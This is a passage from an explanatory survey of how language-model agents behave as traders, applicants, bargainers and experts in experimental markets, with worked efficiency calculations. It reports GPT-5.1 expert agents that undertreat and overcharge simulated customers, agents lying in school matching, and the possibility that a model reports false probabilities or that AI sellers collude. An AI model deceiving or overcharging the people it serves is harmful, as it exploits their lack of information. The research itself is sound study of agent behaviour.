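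The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four sets of medical cases. All 16 combinations of model setup and case set failed the first test, though even a small loss of information counts as failure, such as rounding 28 and 32 percent to 30. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15 percent for Llama, but only 5 to 6 percent for the others. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, one clearly failed, and the other six were consistent with choices that sometimes didn't shift but never shifted the wrong way. Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model believes what it reports, since a sophisticated enough agent could report false probabilities and still pass.

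Newer models do better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used some of the answers to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In the best models, one stated probability gave more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

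Some of the questions described the same decision in different words. A model should act when the probability exceeds one third if the prompt states that threshold, if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or if a bet wins two points when the event happens and loses one when it doesn't. GPT-5.6 Terra used close to the right threshold under all three descriptions. Weaker models changed their threshold with the wording and often used a higher one for bets, although risk aversion could explain the higher threshold.

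Copies of the same model can still hold different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, an average of any number of answers that follow the same reasoning is no steadier than an average of two that follow separate reasoning. Copies that reason separately may disagree about probabilities, but Harsanyi's theorem on adding up utilities assumes that they agree.

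## Efficiency in double auctions

When AI agents trade with one another on people's behalf, those people care more about how much they gain than about how consistent each agent is. Allocative efficiency is the share of the possible gains that a market realizes. To calculate it, we have to know how much a good is worth to each trader, and traders with inconsistent preferences don't give a single value.

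Suppose Ana would sell her lamp for as little as 2 dollars in the morning but wants at least 5 in the evening, while Ben would pay up to 4 dollars in the morning but only 3 in the evening. Moving the lamp from Ana to Ben gains 2 dollars by their morning preferences but loses 2 by their evening preferences.

In *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, Mandler (2016) examines what efficiency could still mean for such people. Under one popular approach, Ana prefers an outcome only if she never ranks it lower, morning or evening. By that standard, no price makes both Ana and Ben sure to gain from trading the lamp, because Ana would need at least 5 dollars and Ben would pay at most 3. Once Ben has the lamp, no price makes both sure to gain from returning it either. Both outcomes are therefore Pareto efficient, so Pareto efficiency doesn't help us choose between them. Mandler shows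 that in some economies every allocation is Pareto efficient. As a remedy, Mandler proposes that a planner add up people's utilities separately for each group of goods, such as health or education. This can single out one best allocation, but the planner has to judge how much one person's gain counts against another's.

Market experiments avoid the problem of inconsistent preferences by assigning reservation prices. The experimenter might tell a buyer that a unit is worth $2.25, and the buyer earns the difference between that value and the price. If the buyer is a language model, the experimenter puts the value in the prompt and instructs the model to maximize its profit. These experiments test how agents pursue assigned values. A model can do this well even if its own preferences are inconsistent, so the results don't show whether those preferences are coherent.

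### Smith's market

In a double auction, buyers make offers called bids and sellers make offers called asks. In the continuous version, traders can make or accept an offer at any time. Niu and Parsons (2018) give the New York Stock Exchange and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange as examples in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*.

The economist Vernon Smith tested this kind of market on students at Purdue University and published the results in 1962. In an earlier experiment by Edward Chamberlin, buyers and sellers had met at random and haggled in pairs. Prices fluctuated, and the traders captured only part of the possible gains from trade. Smith made all bids, asks and trades public, but each student knew only their own reservation price.

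In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Smith's basic market for AI agents, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers who can each trade one unit per round. Both the buyers' and the sellers' reservation prices run from $0.75 to $3.25 in 25-cent steps. To find the largest possible gain, we match the buyer who values a unit most with the seller who can supply it most cheaply, then the next buyer with the next seller, and so on.

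| Trade | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain | Running total | Efficiency so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.25 | $0.75 | $2.50 | $2.50 | 33% |
| 2 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $4.50 | 60% |
| 3 | $2.75 | $1.25 | $1.50 | $6.00 | 80% |
| 4 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 | $7.00 | 93% |
| 5 | $2.25 | $1.75 | $0.50 | $7.50 | 100% |
| 6 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 | $7.50 | 100% |

Six trades yield the maximum surplus of $7.50, and the three best alone yield $6.00, or 80 percent of it. A market can therefore miss half of these trades and still look fairly efficient, provided the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs trade. A seventh trade would lower the total to $7.00, because the buyer values the unit at $1.75 and the seller's cost is $2.25.

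Efficiency depends only on which buyers and sellers trade. Prices don't affect it, because a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. For a given set of traders, the pairing doesn't matter either, because the total gain is always the sum of the buyers' values minus the sum of the sellers' costs. If each buyer trades with the seller who has the same reservation price, all 11 pairs trade and nobody loses money, but efficiency is zero.

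Prices do help to select the right traders. At a price of $2.00, everyone with something to gain wants to trade and everyone who would lose stays out, apart from the buyer and seller at exactly $2.00, who don't mind either way. This is the competitive equilibrium, the price at which the quantity that buyers want equals the quantity that sellers offer. Smith measured how far n actual prices, p₁ to pₙ, were from the equilibrium price p₀ with a coefficient of convergence, which is the typical deviation as a percentage of p₀:

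$$\alpha = 100 \times \frac{d}{p_0}, \qquad d^2 = \frac{(p_1-p_0)^2 + \dots + (p_n-p_0)^2}{n}$$

Over five rounds, the students' α fell from 11.8 to 3.5, so the typical deviation from $2.00 fell from about 24 cents to 7 cents. They made five trades in each of the first three rounds, then seven, then six. Struski and colleagues don't give the students' efficiency, but it can't have exceeded 93 percent in the round with seven trades.

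### Random traders who refuse losses

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and asks. When the programs could not buy above their value or sell below their cost, efficiency rose close to 100 percent. For three decades, it had seemed natural to credit the efficiency of such markets to traders trying to make money, as Smith's students were.

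*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes the origin of Gode and Sunder's random-trading program. In a course on program trading, 12 students traded by hand in a market with an equilibrium price between $82 and $86, and prices soon settled near that range. The students then wrote programs to trade for them and challenged their teachers to enter one. Gode and Sunder's program had one line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. Prices varied more than in the human market, but efficiency was about 99 percent in both. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the high efficiency.

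They also tried random traders that ignored their values and costs, and these did much worse at finding efficient allocations. In Smith's market, for example, if such traders continue until everyone has traded, the buyers' values and the sellers' costs each add up to $22, so the gain is zero.

Sunder distinguishes three ways a market can lose gains from trade: traders make unprofitable trades, they fail to agree on profitable ones, or a trader with little to gain displaces one with more to gain. The ban on losses prevents unprofitable trades, and repeated chances to bid make it likely that a willing buyer and seller eventually agree. Displacement is harder to prevent, but giving priority to the best offer reduces the resulting losses.

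To see how, suppose one unit is for sale at no cost. One buyer values it at 1 dollar and a very large number of others value it at β dollars, where β is less than 1. All of them bid at random between zero and their own value, and the highest bid wins. With so many low-value buyers, one of them will almost certainly bid close to β. The high-value buyer wins only with a bid above that, which has probability 1 − β. Expected efficiency is then

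$$(1-\beta)\cdot 1 + \beta\cdot\beta \;=\; 1-\beta+\beta^2$$

If β is 0.1, the low-value buyer wins only a tenth of the time but wastes most of the gain when it does, so efficiency is 91 percent. Efficiency is also 91 percent if β is 0.9, because the low-value buyer usually wins but wastes only a tenth of the gain. Efficiency is lowest, at 75 percent, when β is 0.5. If a lottery assigned the unit instead, a low-value buyer would almost always get it, and efficiency could be close to zero. According to Sunder, letting sellers make offers too raises the minimum from 75 to 81 percent, because a low-value buyer must then beat both the other buyer's bid and the seller's ask.

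No bidder weighs the profit from a bid against its chance of winning. That tradeoff comes from the auction rule, which ranks the bids. In Gary Becker's model, shoppers who choose at random produce orderly demand in much the same way, but they take prices as given, while these traders set prices themselves.

### What the random traders still get right

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the ban on losses is a property of the traders, not a market rule. Economists call this property individual rationality, which means that traders take part only in trades that leave them no worse off. Gode and Sunder had described the ban as a budget constraint, but a buyer with 500 dollars who values a unit at 100 can afford to overpay. To prevent that, an exchange would have to find out how much each buyer values the unit and confiscate any extra money. Since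 random traders reach efficient outcomes only when they are individually rational, Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that behavior matters as well as rules. They also cite a 1975 theorem by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter, in which random proposals of this kind lead to a Pareto efficient outcome in a much wider class of economies.

A utility function can describe even the random traders. A buyer that wants to avoid losses but is indifferent among all other outcomes might bid as they do. The 1993 experiment therefore shows that traders don't need to maximize profit, but it doesn't show that their preferences can be incoherent.

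However, incoherent traders can also do well. Suppose that in Smith's market each trader's valuation of a unit varies by up to 20 cents around the assigned value, and that everyone trades at $2.00. We can ignore the two traders at exactly $2.00, since they add nothing. The buyer with an assigned value of $2.25 always thinks the unit is worth at least $2.05, and so buys. The buyer at $1.75 never thinks it is worth more than $1.95, and so doesn't. The sellers also make the right choices, so efficiency is 100 percent. Yet a trader outside the market could sell a unit to the first buyer for $2.40 at one moment, buy it back for $2.10 at another, and repeat. The market can therefore be fully efficient even when individual traders are exploitable, as long as their errors don't carry their valuations across the market price.

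Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the claim that random traders' prices converge. In their simulations, the typical standard deviation of prices within a round was 8.53 for random traders, compared with 1.70 in markets with people. It was 1.74 for traders that used past bids and asks to estimate their chances of trading and then chose the most profitable offer.

*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) found that when supply and demand are not symmetric, random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium, by a predictable amount. Suppose every seller has a cost of 1 dollar and there are more sellers than buyers. The equilibrium price is 1 dollar, but random sellers ask anything from 1 dollar up, so the average price has to be higher. When Cliff and Bruten gave their traders a simple form of learning, the results came significantly closer to those of people.

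*Time Matters* (Hanifan, Watson, Cliff and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a failure to reach human levels of efficiency. But wrong prices alone don't show lower efficiency. In the example, all sellers have the same cost, so which of them sells doesn't affect efficiency. If every buyer who values a unit above 1 dollar eventually gets one, efficiency is 100 percent, even though the buyers pay too much.

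The details of the rules matter more for efficiency. In Gode and Sunder's market, each trade canceled all the remaining bids and asks, so everyone drew new random prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* studies a market where the old offers stay in place. Refusing losses is then no longer enough for efficiency. Learning raises efficiency sharply in this market, although it slightly lowered it under the original rule.

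### Clever traders who slow the market down

A profitable strategy can also make a market less efficient. The economist Todd Kaplan won the Santa Fe Institute's 1990 tournament for trading programs with a simple one. It waited until the best bid and the best ask were close together, or until time was running out, and then took the deal. Hanifan and colleagues explain that such "snipers" depend on others to bring the bids and asks together. When too many traders wait, efficiency falls. As with Ana and Ben in the prisoner's dilemma, each trader may have a good reason for a choice that costs the group money.

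Greed can have the same effect. If every trader in Smith's market held out for a profit of more than $1.25, the highest bid would be below $2.00 and the lowest ask above it. Nobody would trade, and all $7.50 would be lost.

### Language models in Smith's market

In September 2026, Struski and colleagues reported an experiment that replaced the students with language models. They ran separate markets for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with all 22 traders in each market using the same model. They ran each market ten times, for five rounds each time.

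A round had up to 300 turns. On each turn, the software picked a random trader who had not yet traded in that round. The model saw its own reservation price, the best bid and ask, and the history of offers, and could then make an offer or pass. A new bid had to be higher than the current best bid. If it also reached the best ask, the two traded at the ask price. The rules for sellers mirrored these. The prompt forbade trades at a loss, but the software would have allowed them.

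The table shows average efficiency, with the average number of trades in parentheses.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% (2.6) | 59% (3.8) | 56% (3.0) | 36% (2.2) | 67% (3.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% (5.4) | 70% (4.6) | 66% (3.9) | 58% (3.3) | 72% (4.1) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% (5.5) | 86% (5.7) | 89% (5.7) | 89% (5.8) | 91% (6.2) |

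Only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily. Its α also fell from 27.6 to 11.7, so its prices in the last round were about as scattered as the students' prices in their first. The α of the two larger models rose and fell without a clear trend, ending at 15.6 for GPT-5.4 and 28.1 for Gemini.

Jia and Yuan had already tried to repeat Smith's experiment with language models in 2024, and reported that prices did not converge to equilibrium. According to Struski and colleagues, that study used different models and a different matching rule, and did not average over repeated runs. The 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest, and GPT-5.4 mini's results suggest that its negative conclusion was too broad.

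### One cent at a time

A round typically began with an opening offer, often far from what the other side wanted. Traders then improved on the best bid or ask, nearly always by one cent. This kept their potential profit high, but another trader could outdo them by another cent on the next turn.

The models differed in how small the gap between the best bid and ask had to be before they accepted the other side's offer. Gemini traders accepted when it was about 50 cents on average, while GPT-5.4 traders mostly waited until it was almost zero. In GPT-5.4 mini's markets, buyers accepted at around 25 cents, while sellers usually waited for a smaller gap. Mini's buyers also improved their offers in bigger steps. Nearly 40 percent of their improvements were larger than 25 cents, while over 90 percent of the sellers' were one cent. The supply and demand schedules mirror each other, so this difference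 must come from how the model plays the two roles.

If traders only ever move by one cent, the 300-turn limit lets them close gaps totaling at most 3 dollars, or 50 cents for each of six trades. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might trade more with a higher limit, but reply that slowness is itself a problem because the market is inefficient until it reaches equilibrium. That is fair for a market with a real deadline, but the prompt told the models only that a cap existed, not how many turns it allowed, so they had little basis for judging when to speed up.

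Missing trades don't account for all the losses. GPT-5.4's markets averaged 2.2 trades in the fourth round and realized an average of 36 percent of the gains, while two perfectly matched trades would have realized 60 percent. Either the wrong traders often got the deals, or some runs had hardly any trades and pulled the average down. For GPT-5.4 mini, the main cause must be that the wrong traders got the deals, because its markets averaged between five and six trades in the first round and still lost 21 percent of the gains.

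Scattered prices make displacement easy. In that round, mini's prices were typically about 55 cents from equilibrium. At a price of $2.50, a seller with a cost of $2.25 can profit. If this seller displaces one with a cost of $1.75, the market loses 50 cents, or nearly 7 percent of the maximum.

The researchers could see written reasoning only from Gemini. Its traders wrote more about strategy and profit margins when they raised an offer by a cent, and more about urgency and certainty when they accepted a deal. This fits the idea that they cared about profit early and about completing a trade later, but the researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect what drives a choice.

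Other researchers have treated repeated one-cent price cuts, together with prices above the competitive level, as signs that AI sellers are colluding. Struski and colleagues point out that this assumes independent AI traders would reach the competitive price. Their own traders often didn't, so an outsider could mistake a habit shared by copies of one model for a common goal.

### Were the traders coherent?

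The GPT-5.4 traders together wasted half the gains from trade. The study didn't measure whether they were coherent, and some of their behavior suggests that they weren't good at pursuing profit. The result therefore isn't clear evidence that capable agents, each pursuing its own profit, can form an inefficient market, which would be the reverse of what the random traders showed.

Once one side of a GPT-5.4 market had made the opening offer, the other side almost always replied with an offer at its own reservation price. If that offer waits in the market and someone accepts it, the trader earns nothing. The trader could safely have asked for a few cents more, because it could have changed the offer later. Holding out for the last cent also hurt the traders. Ten of the 22 could have made a profit at the equilibrium price, but the fourth round averaged only 2.2 trades, so most traders made no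 profit. The sniper program is a clearer example of individual success that harms the group, because it won its tournament.

A researcher could not tell from the trading records alone whether the models were coherent. A seller who ignores a bid of $2.40 and later accepts $2.10 may have contradictory preferences, or may have hoped for a bid of $2.60 that never came. To tell which, the researcher would have to know what the seller expected at each point, or give the same models a separate test of coherence.

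Such a comparison is possible for only two models. GPT-5.4 mini scored higher than the standard GPT-5.4 when Ajayi and colleagues tested whether models reliably prefer improved versions of an outcome, and it also produced the more efficient market. Two models are too few to establish a link, especially since the tasks have little in common. Struski and colleagues also caution that they did not design their study to compare models by size.

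We can't tell how much of the loss comes from the language models and how much from the market until someone runs random traders under the same rules. Gode and Sunder's random traders reached about 99 percent efficiency, but they had new prices after every trade and no limit of 300 turns, and research on resampling suggests that such details can change the result.

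## Efficiency in matching, bargaining and expert services

Traders who bid and ask at random but refuse losses can make a double auction almost fully efficient, so the auction's rules seem to produce much of that efficiency. In other institutions, efficiency may depend more on the agents. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested language models in such institutions, again by assigning preferences in the prompt.

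### Matching without prices

Public schools assign places through a matching mechanism rather than selling them to the highest bidder. The mechanism uses the students' rankings of the schools and each school's priorities among the students. Suppose Mia, Noah and Omar apply to three schools with one place each. All three students rank School Z last, so its priorities don't matter.

| | First | Second | Third |
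|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | X | Y | Z |
| Noah | X | Y | Z |
| Omar | Y | X | Z |
| School X | Omar | Mia | Noah |
| School Y | Mia | Noah | Omar |

A matching is stable if nobody would rather be unmatched, and no student and school both prefer each other to the match they got. A mechanism is strategy-proof if a student can never get a better school by submitting a false ranking.

The Boston mechanism, which Boston's public schools used, makes every acceptance final. Mia and Noah apply to X, which takes Mia, while Omar gets Y. Noah then applies to Y, finds it full and ends up at Z. This assignment isn't stable, because Noah prefers Y to Z and Y ranks Noah above Omar. Noah can get into Y by falsely listing it first, and Omar then ends up at Z. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) explains that favoring first choices makes the mechanism efficient when students are truthful but also gives them a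 reason to lie.

Under deferred acceptance, acceptances are provisional. X first holds Mia and rejects Noah. Noah then applies to Y and displaces Omar, Omar applies to X and displaces Mia, and Mia applies to Y and displaces Noah. The result is stable, and Noah gets Z whatever ranking he submits. But Mia, now at Y, and Omar, at X, would both gain by swapping, so the matching is inefficient for the students. It is still Pareto efficient if the schools' priorities count too, because the schools would lose from the swap.

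Two other mechanisms assign X to Mia and Y to Omar if everyone is truthful. Top trading cycles lets them exchange their priorities and is strategy-proof. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which isn't strategy-proof, removes Y from Noah's list and starts again, because his brief hold on Y displaced Omar without helping Noah. A fifth mechanism, random serial dictatorship, ignores priorities and lets the students choose in random order, so they have no reason to lie.

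*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested all five mechanisms on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five applicants sought five places, which the prompt described as jobs, high schools or nurseries. Each agent had a strict ranking and the goal of matching as high on it as possible. The agents also knew everyone else's rankings, which made it easier to find lies that would get them a better match. The researchers used five sets of rankings and ran each combination of model, scenario, rankings and mechanism 100 times. They counted a matching as efficient if it was Pareto efficient for the applicants alone.

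Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86 percent of runs in every combination. When agents negotiated freely with randomly assigned partners, even the best combination was stable in only 60 percent of runs. Random serial dictatorship was efficient at least 99 percent of the time, compared with at most 46 percent for negotiation with random partners. Negotiation worked better when applicants could choose whom to approach, and in three combinations it was stable in 99 or 100 percent of runs. Agents therefore did not always need formal matching rules to reach good outcomes, but the rules made those outcomes much more reliable.

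The agents were also more truthful than people. On two sets of rankings from earlier experiments, 95 percent of the agents were truthful under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55 percent of people. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, 87 percent of the agents and 70 percent of people were truthful. The agents were more truthful under the strategy-proof mechanism, deferred acceptance, as theory predicts, but people were more truthful under the efficiency-adjusted version.

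Many agents lied under the Boston mechanism. Most of those who did got a match at least as good as if everyone had been truthful, though some may have benefited from other agents' lies rather than their own. Lying often backfired under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism.

The lies also made the Boston mechanism less efficient than top trading cycles or the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, although all three are efficient when everyone is truthful. In our example, Noah's lie only passes the worst school on to Omar. In larger markets, lying can hurt students on average. *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (2025) considers 1,000 students and 1,000 schools with random preferences. The average student gets their 7th choice if everyone is truthful, but only their 145th in one equilibrium, where no student could do better by changing their own ranking.

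Agents can't gain by lying under top trading cycles, yet in most settings only 70 to 90 percent of Gemini's agents were truthful. In some of the job markets, fewer than half of the matchings were efficient. The story affected efficiency even though it didn't change the rules or rankings. Across all the institutions, 60 percent of matchings were efficient with the job market story and 67 percent with each of the other stories.

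Some agents named the mechanism or its best strategy in their written reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither. They may have been recalling textbook advice. If so, they might do worse under a mechanism nobody has written about.

### Bargaining over two goods

Bargainers have to find good deals themselves. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, in 30 trials for each model and set of rules. Both agents in a trial used the same model. They divided 100 units each of goods A and B. In the basic version, the first agent values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the second agent's values are the reverse. The efficiency ratio of an outcome o is

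$$\text{Eff}(o) = \frac{\sum_i v_i(o)}{\sum_i v_i(o^*)}$$

where v_i is agent i's value for an outcome and o* is the outcome with the highest total. Here the best outcome gives each agent all of the good it values more, for a total of 400. Splitting both goods evenly yields 300, so its efficiency is 75 percent. Even the worst way of dividing everything yields 50 percent.

When the agents could talk freely, the deals they reached averaged 75 percent for Llama 3.1 and 76 percent for Llama 4 Scout, about what even splits would give. A few conversations ended without a recorded deal, though the agents had reached one in two of the three that the researchers read in full. When the agents had to make offers in a fixed format, every trial ended in a deal. Llama 4 Scout's average rose to 84 percent, but Llama 3.1's barely changed, from 75 to 76 percent. Adding a program that checked messages for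 rule violations made outcomes less variable but didn't clearly raise the averages.

The study also lists individual rationality, the condition that no agent loses from a deal, but doesn't report how often the agents met it. They could hardly have violated it in this game, because agents get zero if they don't reach a deal and any share of the goods is worth at least zero.

A separate auction tested whether agents would bid their true values. Three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy under this rule. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1's was in only one. Efficiency alone would not have revealed this difference, because the bidder who valued the item most won every trial with both models. Llama 3.1's bids ranged from 75 to 100, so an error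 could have cost the bidder money only if a rival had valued the item at more than 75.

Newer models can also miss gains. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) had two Claude Sonnet 5 agents trade resources with different amounts of information. In one example the paper highlights, they realized 50 percent of the possible gain with the least information, 75 percent with full information and all of it with an intermediate amount. One selected example can't establish a pattern, but it shows that giving agents more information doesn't always help.

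Some losses would occur even with perfectly rational agents. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that even its strongest agents left some gains unrealized, and it cites the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem as context. Suppose a seller would accept 4 dollars and a buyer would pay 5, but neither knows the other's limit. Each has a reason to hold out for a better price, and if the seller asks for 5 and the buyer offers 4, they miss a worthwhile trade. The theorem, raised earlier as an objection to contracts, implies that no rules can always prevent such losses if trade is voluntary and unsubsidized.

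*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) varies the model's capability, provider and prompt in supply-chain bargaining to separate their effects, and compares the outcomes with a known equilibrium.

### Experts who know more than their customers

A driver can tell whether a repair fixed the car, but not whether a cheaper one would have been enough or whether the mechanic did all the work on the bill. Economists call such services credence goods. An expert can undertreat customers by doing too little, overtreat them by doing too much, or overcharge them for work not done.

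In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) created such a market with four experts and four customers, all played by GPT-5.1. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem and doesn't know which. A major treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a minor one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A solution is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays away gets 1.6. Honest treatment therefore yields 4 for a big problem and 8 for a small one, or 6 on average. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain, from 1.6 to 6, that the market realizes.

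A selfish expert in a single round should always provide the minor treatment and charge for the major one. Customers should expect this, and competition should push the higher price down to 3. But experts with no particular goal charged about 5 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one. If such an expert undertreats and overcharges a customer, the customer gets 10 half the time and always pays 8, losing 3 on average. The customers stayed away, but when the rules required experts to solve the problem, every customer came, whatever the experts' instructions.

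In another version of the experiment, customers could see which treatment they received, so experts had to charge for the one they provided. Customers can then infer an expert's incentives from the markups. Experts with no set goal charged about 4 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one, which left profits of 2 and 1. All the customers came, although they would average 1 if experts always chose the more profitable minor treatment, less than they would get by staying away. They seem to have considered the prices but not the incentives those prices gave the experts.

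In 16-round markets, prices fell and most customers took part. The table shows average efficiency and income per round when customers couldn't recognize individual experts.

| Experts' instructions | Efficiency | Expert's income | Customer's income | Efficiency, treatment visible | Expert's income, treatment visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 47% | 2.04 | 1.61 | 9% | 0.69 |
| Maximize own payoff | 50% | 1.31 | 2.50 | 20% | 0.54 |
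| Care only about fairness | 89% | −0.01 | 5.55 | 75% | 0.85 |
| Maximize joint payoff | 87% | −0.82 | 6.23 | 95% | 0.31 |

Instructing the experts to care about others nearly eliminated undertreatment and raised efficiency far more than making the treatment visible did. Customers got the benefit, while the experts who maximized the joint payoff lost money unless the treatment was visible. These losses are compatible with coherent preferences. As in the double auction, prices don't change the total gain, so an expert who cares only about that total has no reason to charge more. But a business that deployed such an expert would probably want to instruct it differently.

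The first two efficiency figures are suspiciously high. Nearly all experts in those markets intended to undertreat big problems, so income should average at most 3 per customer, or 32 percent efficiency. The figures may be higher because customers had small problems more than half the time. That possibility also makes it hard to interpret the effect of letting customers recognize experts, which raised efficiency to 78 percent for experts with no goal but lowered it to 19 percent for selfish ones.

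In the no-safeguards market, an expert and a customer had almost the same combined income whether they were people (3.57, in an earlier version of the market) or agents with no goal (3.65). People scored only 13 percent, but comparing that score with the agents' is misleading because human experts received 1.6 when they had no customers, and the score subtracts those payments.

### Preferences that are reliable only above a threshold

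Agents may also have to choose whom to work with. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, form groups to answer questions. All three models date from 2024, so the numbers may not apply to current ones. The paper assigns each group a value by taking the highest score among its members on each of three skills, averaging the three scores, and subtracting a coordination penalty of 0.15 × n^1.3, where n is the group's size. The members share this value equally.

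The researchers don't assume that agents always recognize the better group. They require only that

$$v_i(S) > v_i(T) + \epsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{agent } i \text{ prefers } S \text{ to } T$$

where v_i(S) is agent i's share in group S and ε is the threshold. They estimate ε at 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3. Suppose three groups offer a GPT-4 agent 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. It must prefer the first to the third, but may also prefer the third to the second and the second to the first. Like the coffee drinker who can't taste one lump of sugar, it can have a cycle of preferences. The estimates are also lenient, because they mark the gap above which an agent chooses the worse group less than half the time, whereas the definition allows no errors above the threshold.

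Guo and colleagues call a grouping Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another group or work alone. Groups can't refuse newcomers. They prove that if ε is less than half the smallest difference between an agent's possible shares, a stable grouping exists and agents moving one at a time will reach it. Here that limit is about 0.04, far below the estimates of ε. The proof also assumes that any move that benefits an agent raises the total value of all the groups.

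For less reliable agents, the researchers derive a lower bound on the probability of stability from how consistently the agents repeat their answers. They count about five close comparisons, with 86 percent consistency, and ten easier ones, with 98 percent:

$$0.86^5 \times 0.98^{10} \times 0.90 \approx 0.35$$

The last factor is the chance that consistent agents reach a stable grouping. The researchers estimated it from the experiment, but their formula guarantees only 0.38, which lowers the bound to about 14 percent. Even the 14 percent bound assumes that errors in different comparisons are independent.

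The observed rate was 73 percent when the agents were prompted to work through skills, value and coordination costs, and 42 percent when they were prompted only for a preference. But the researchers judged stability by the agents' own answers, which don't fit the assigned values. The formula gives every agent at least 0.51 alone and at most 0.19 in a pair. The gap exceeds all three thresholds, so every agent should have worked alone, yet the groups averaged 2.1 members. Three pairs would produce at most 35 percent of the value of six agents working separately. The agents may have cared about something the formula leaves out, such as answering the questions correctly.

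## Testing a group as if it were one chooser

Market and bargaining experiments measure what a group of agents achieves, but they don't show whether one utility function could have produced the group's choices. To test this, a researcher must define what counts as a group choice, and the same agents can pass the test under one definition and fail it under another.

### Votes, purchases and trades

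One method is to have the members vote on pairs of options, then apply the two conditions that Song and colleagues tested to the vote shares. Weak stochastic transitivity holds if the majority's choices form a ranking, which may differ from every member's own. The mixture condition holds if the votes could have come from members who are each coherent but disagree with one another.

A group's preferences over a long list of options almost always contain a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under its model of how voters differ, that the chance of a cycle approaches 100 percent as the number of options grows. If three agents rank everything at random, any three options have a 5.6 percent chance of forming a cycle. The chance of at least one cycle is at least 60 percent with 50 options and at least 94 percent with 150. The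 share of triples that form cycles is therefore more informative than whether a cycle exists. For three agents, that share should be well below 5.6 percent if the group is more coherent than chance.

A second method is to give every member a budget, vary the prices and apply GARP to the group's average purchases. Averaging matters because the members' individual purchases, pooled into one record, can fail GARP even when the averages pass. Suppose one shopper always spends three quarters of a 12-dollar budget on x and another spends one quarter, at the prices used in the two-week example. The second shopper buys (3, 4.5) in the first week and the first shopper buys (4.5, 3) in the second. Those two purchases contradict each other, so the pooled record fails GARP, but the averages, (6, 3) and (3, 6), fit the utility function xy exactly. The pooled test checks whether the members have the same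 tastes rather than whether the group's total demand is coherent. Passing the test on averages still reveals little about the members, since a large group of random shoppers would pass too.

The third method is to offer the group trades, as in the example of John and David's pizzas. The researcher starts the group with each option in turn and offers it every other option, which makes 20 offers for five pizzas. John and David would accept eight of them. The accepted trades contain no cycle, but the same would be true of a group that refused every offer. The researcher must therefore check the refusals too, because John and David's refusals to trade anchovy ruled out a utility function.

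### Households whose members disagree

Economists have faced the same problem with couples, who shop together but may want different things. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, worked out how to test whether a household's purchases could have come from coherent members who reach Pareto-efficient decisions. For a couple, the model requires each purchase t to maximize

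$$U^1 + \mu_t\,U^2$$

within the budget, where U¹ and U² are the members' utilities and μ_t is the second member's bargaining power. If μ_t never changes, the couple maximizes a single function and must satisfy GARP. If it changes from one purchase to the next, the couple may fail GARP even though both members are coherent.

The collective test can still reject some purchases. Suppose that each week one of tea, coffee and cocoa costs 3 dollars and the others cost 1 dollar each. Each drink is the expensive one once in three weeks, and the couple always spends its 3 dollars on that drink. Each alternative was cheaper, so at least one member must prefer the drink they bought to it. Because this holds in all three weeks, the members must rank the drinks in opposite orders, with the same drink in the middle. One member therefore prefers the first alternative to the middle drink, and the other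 prefers the second. In the week they bought the middle drink, they could have made both members better off by buying both alternatives for 2 dollars, so no coherent couple that decides efficiently would make these purchases.

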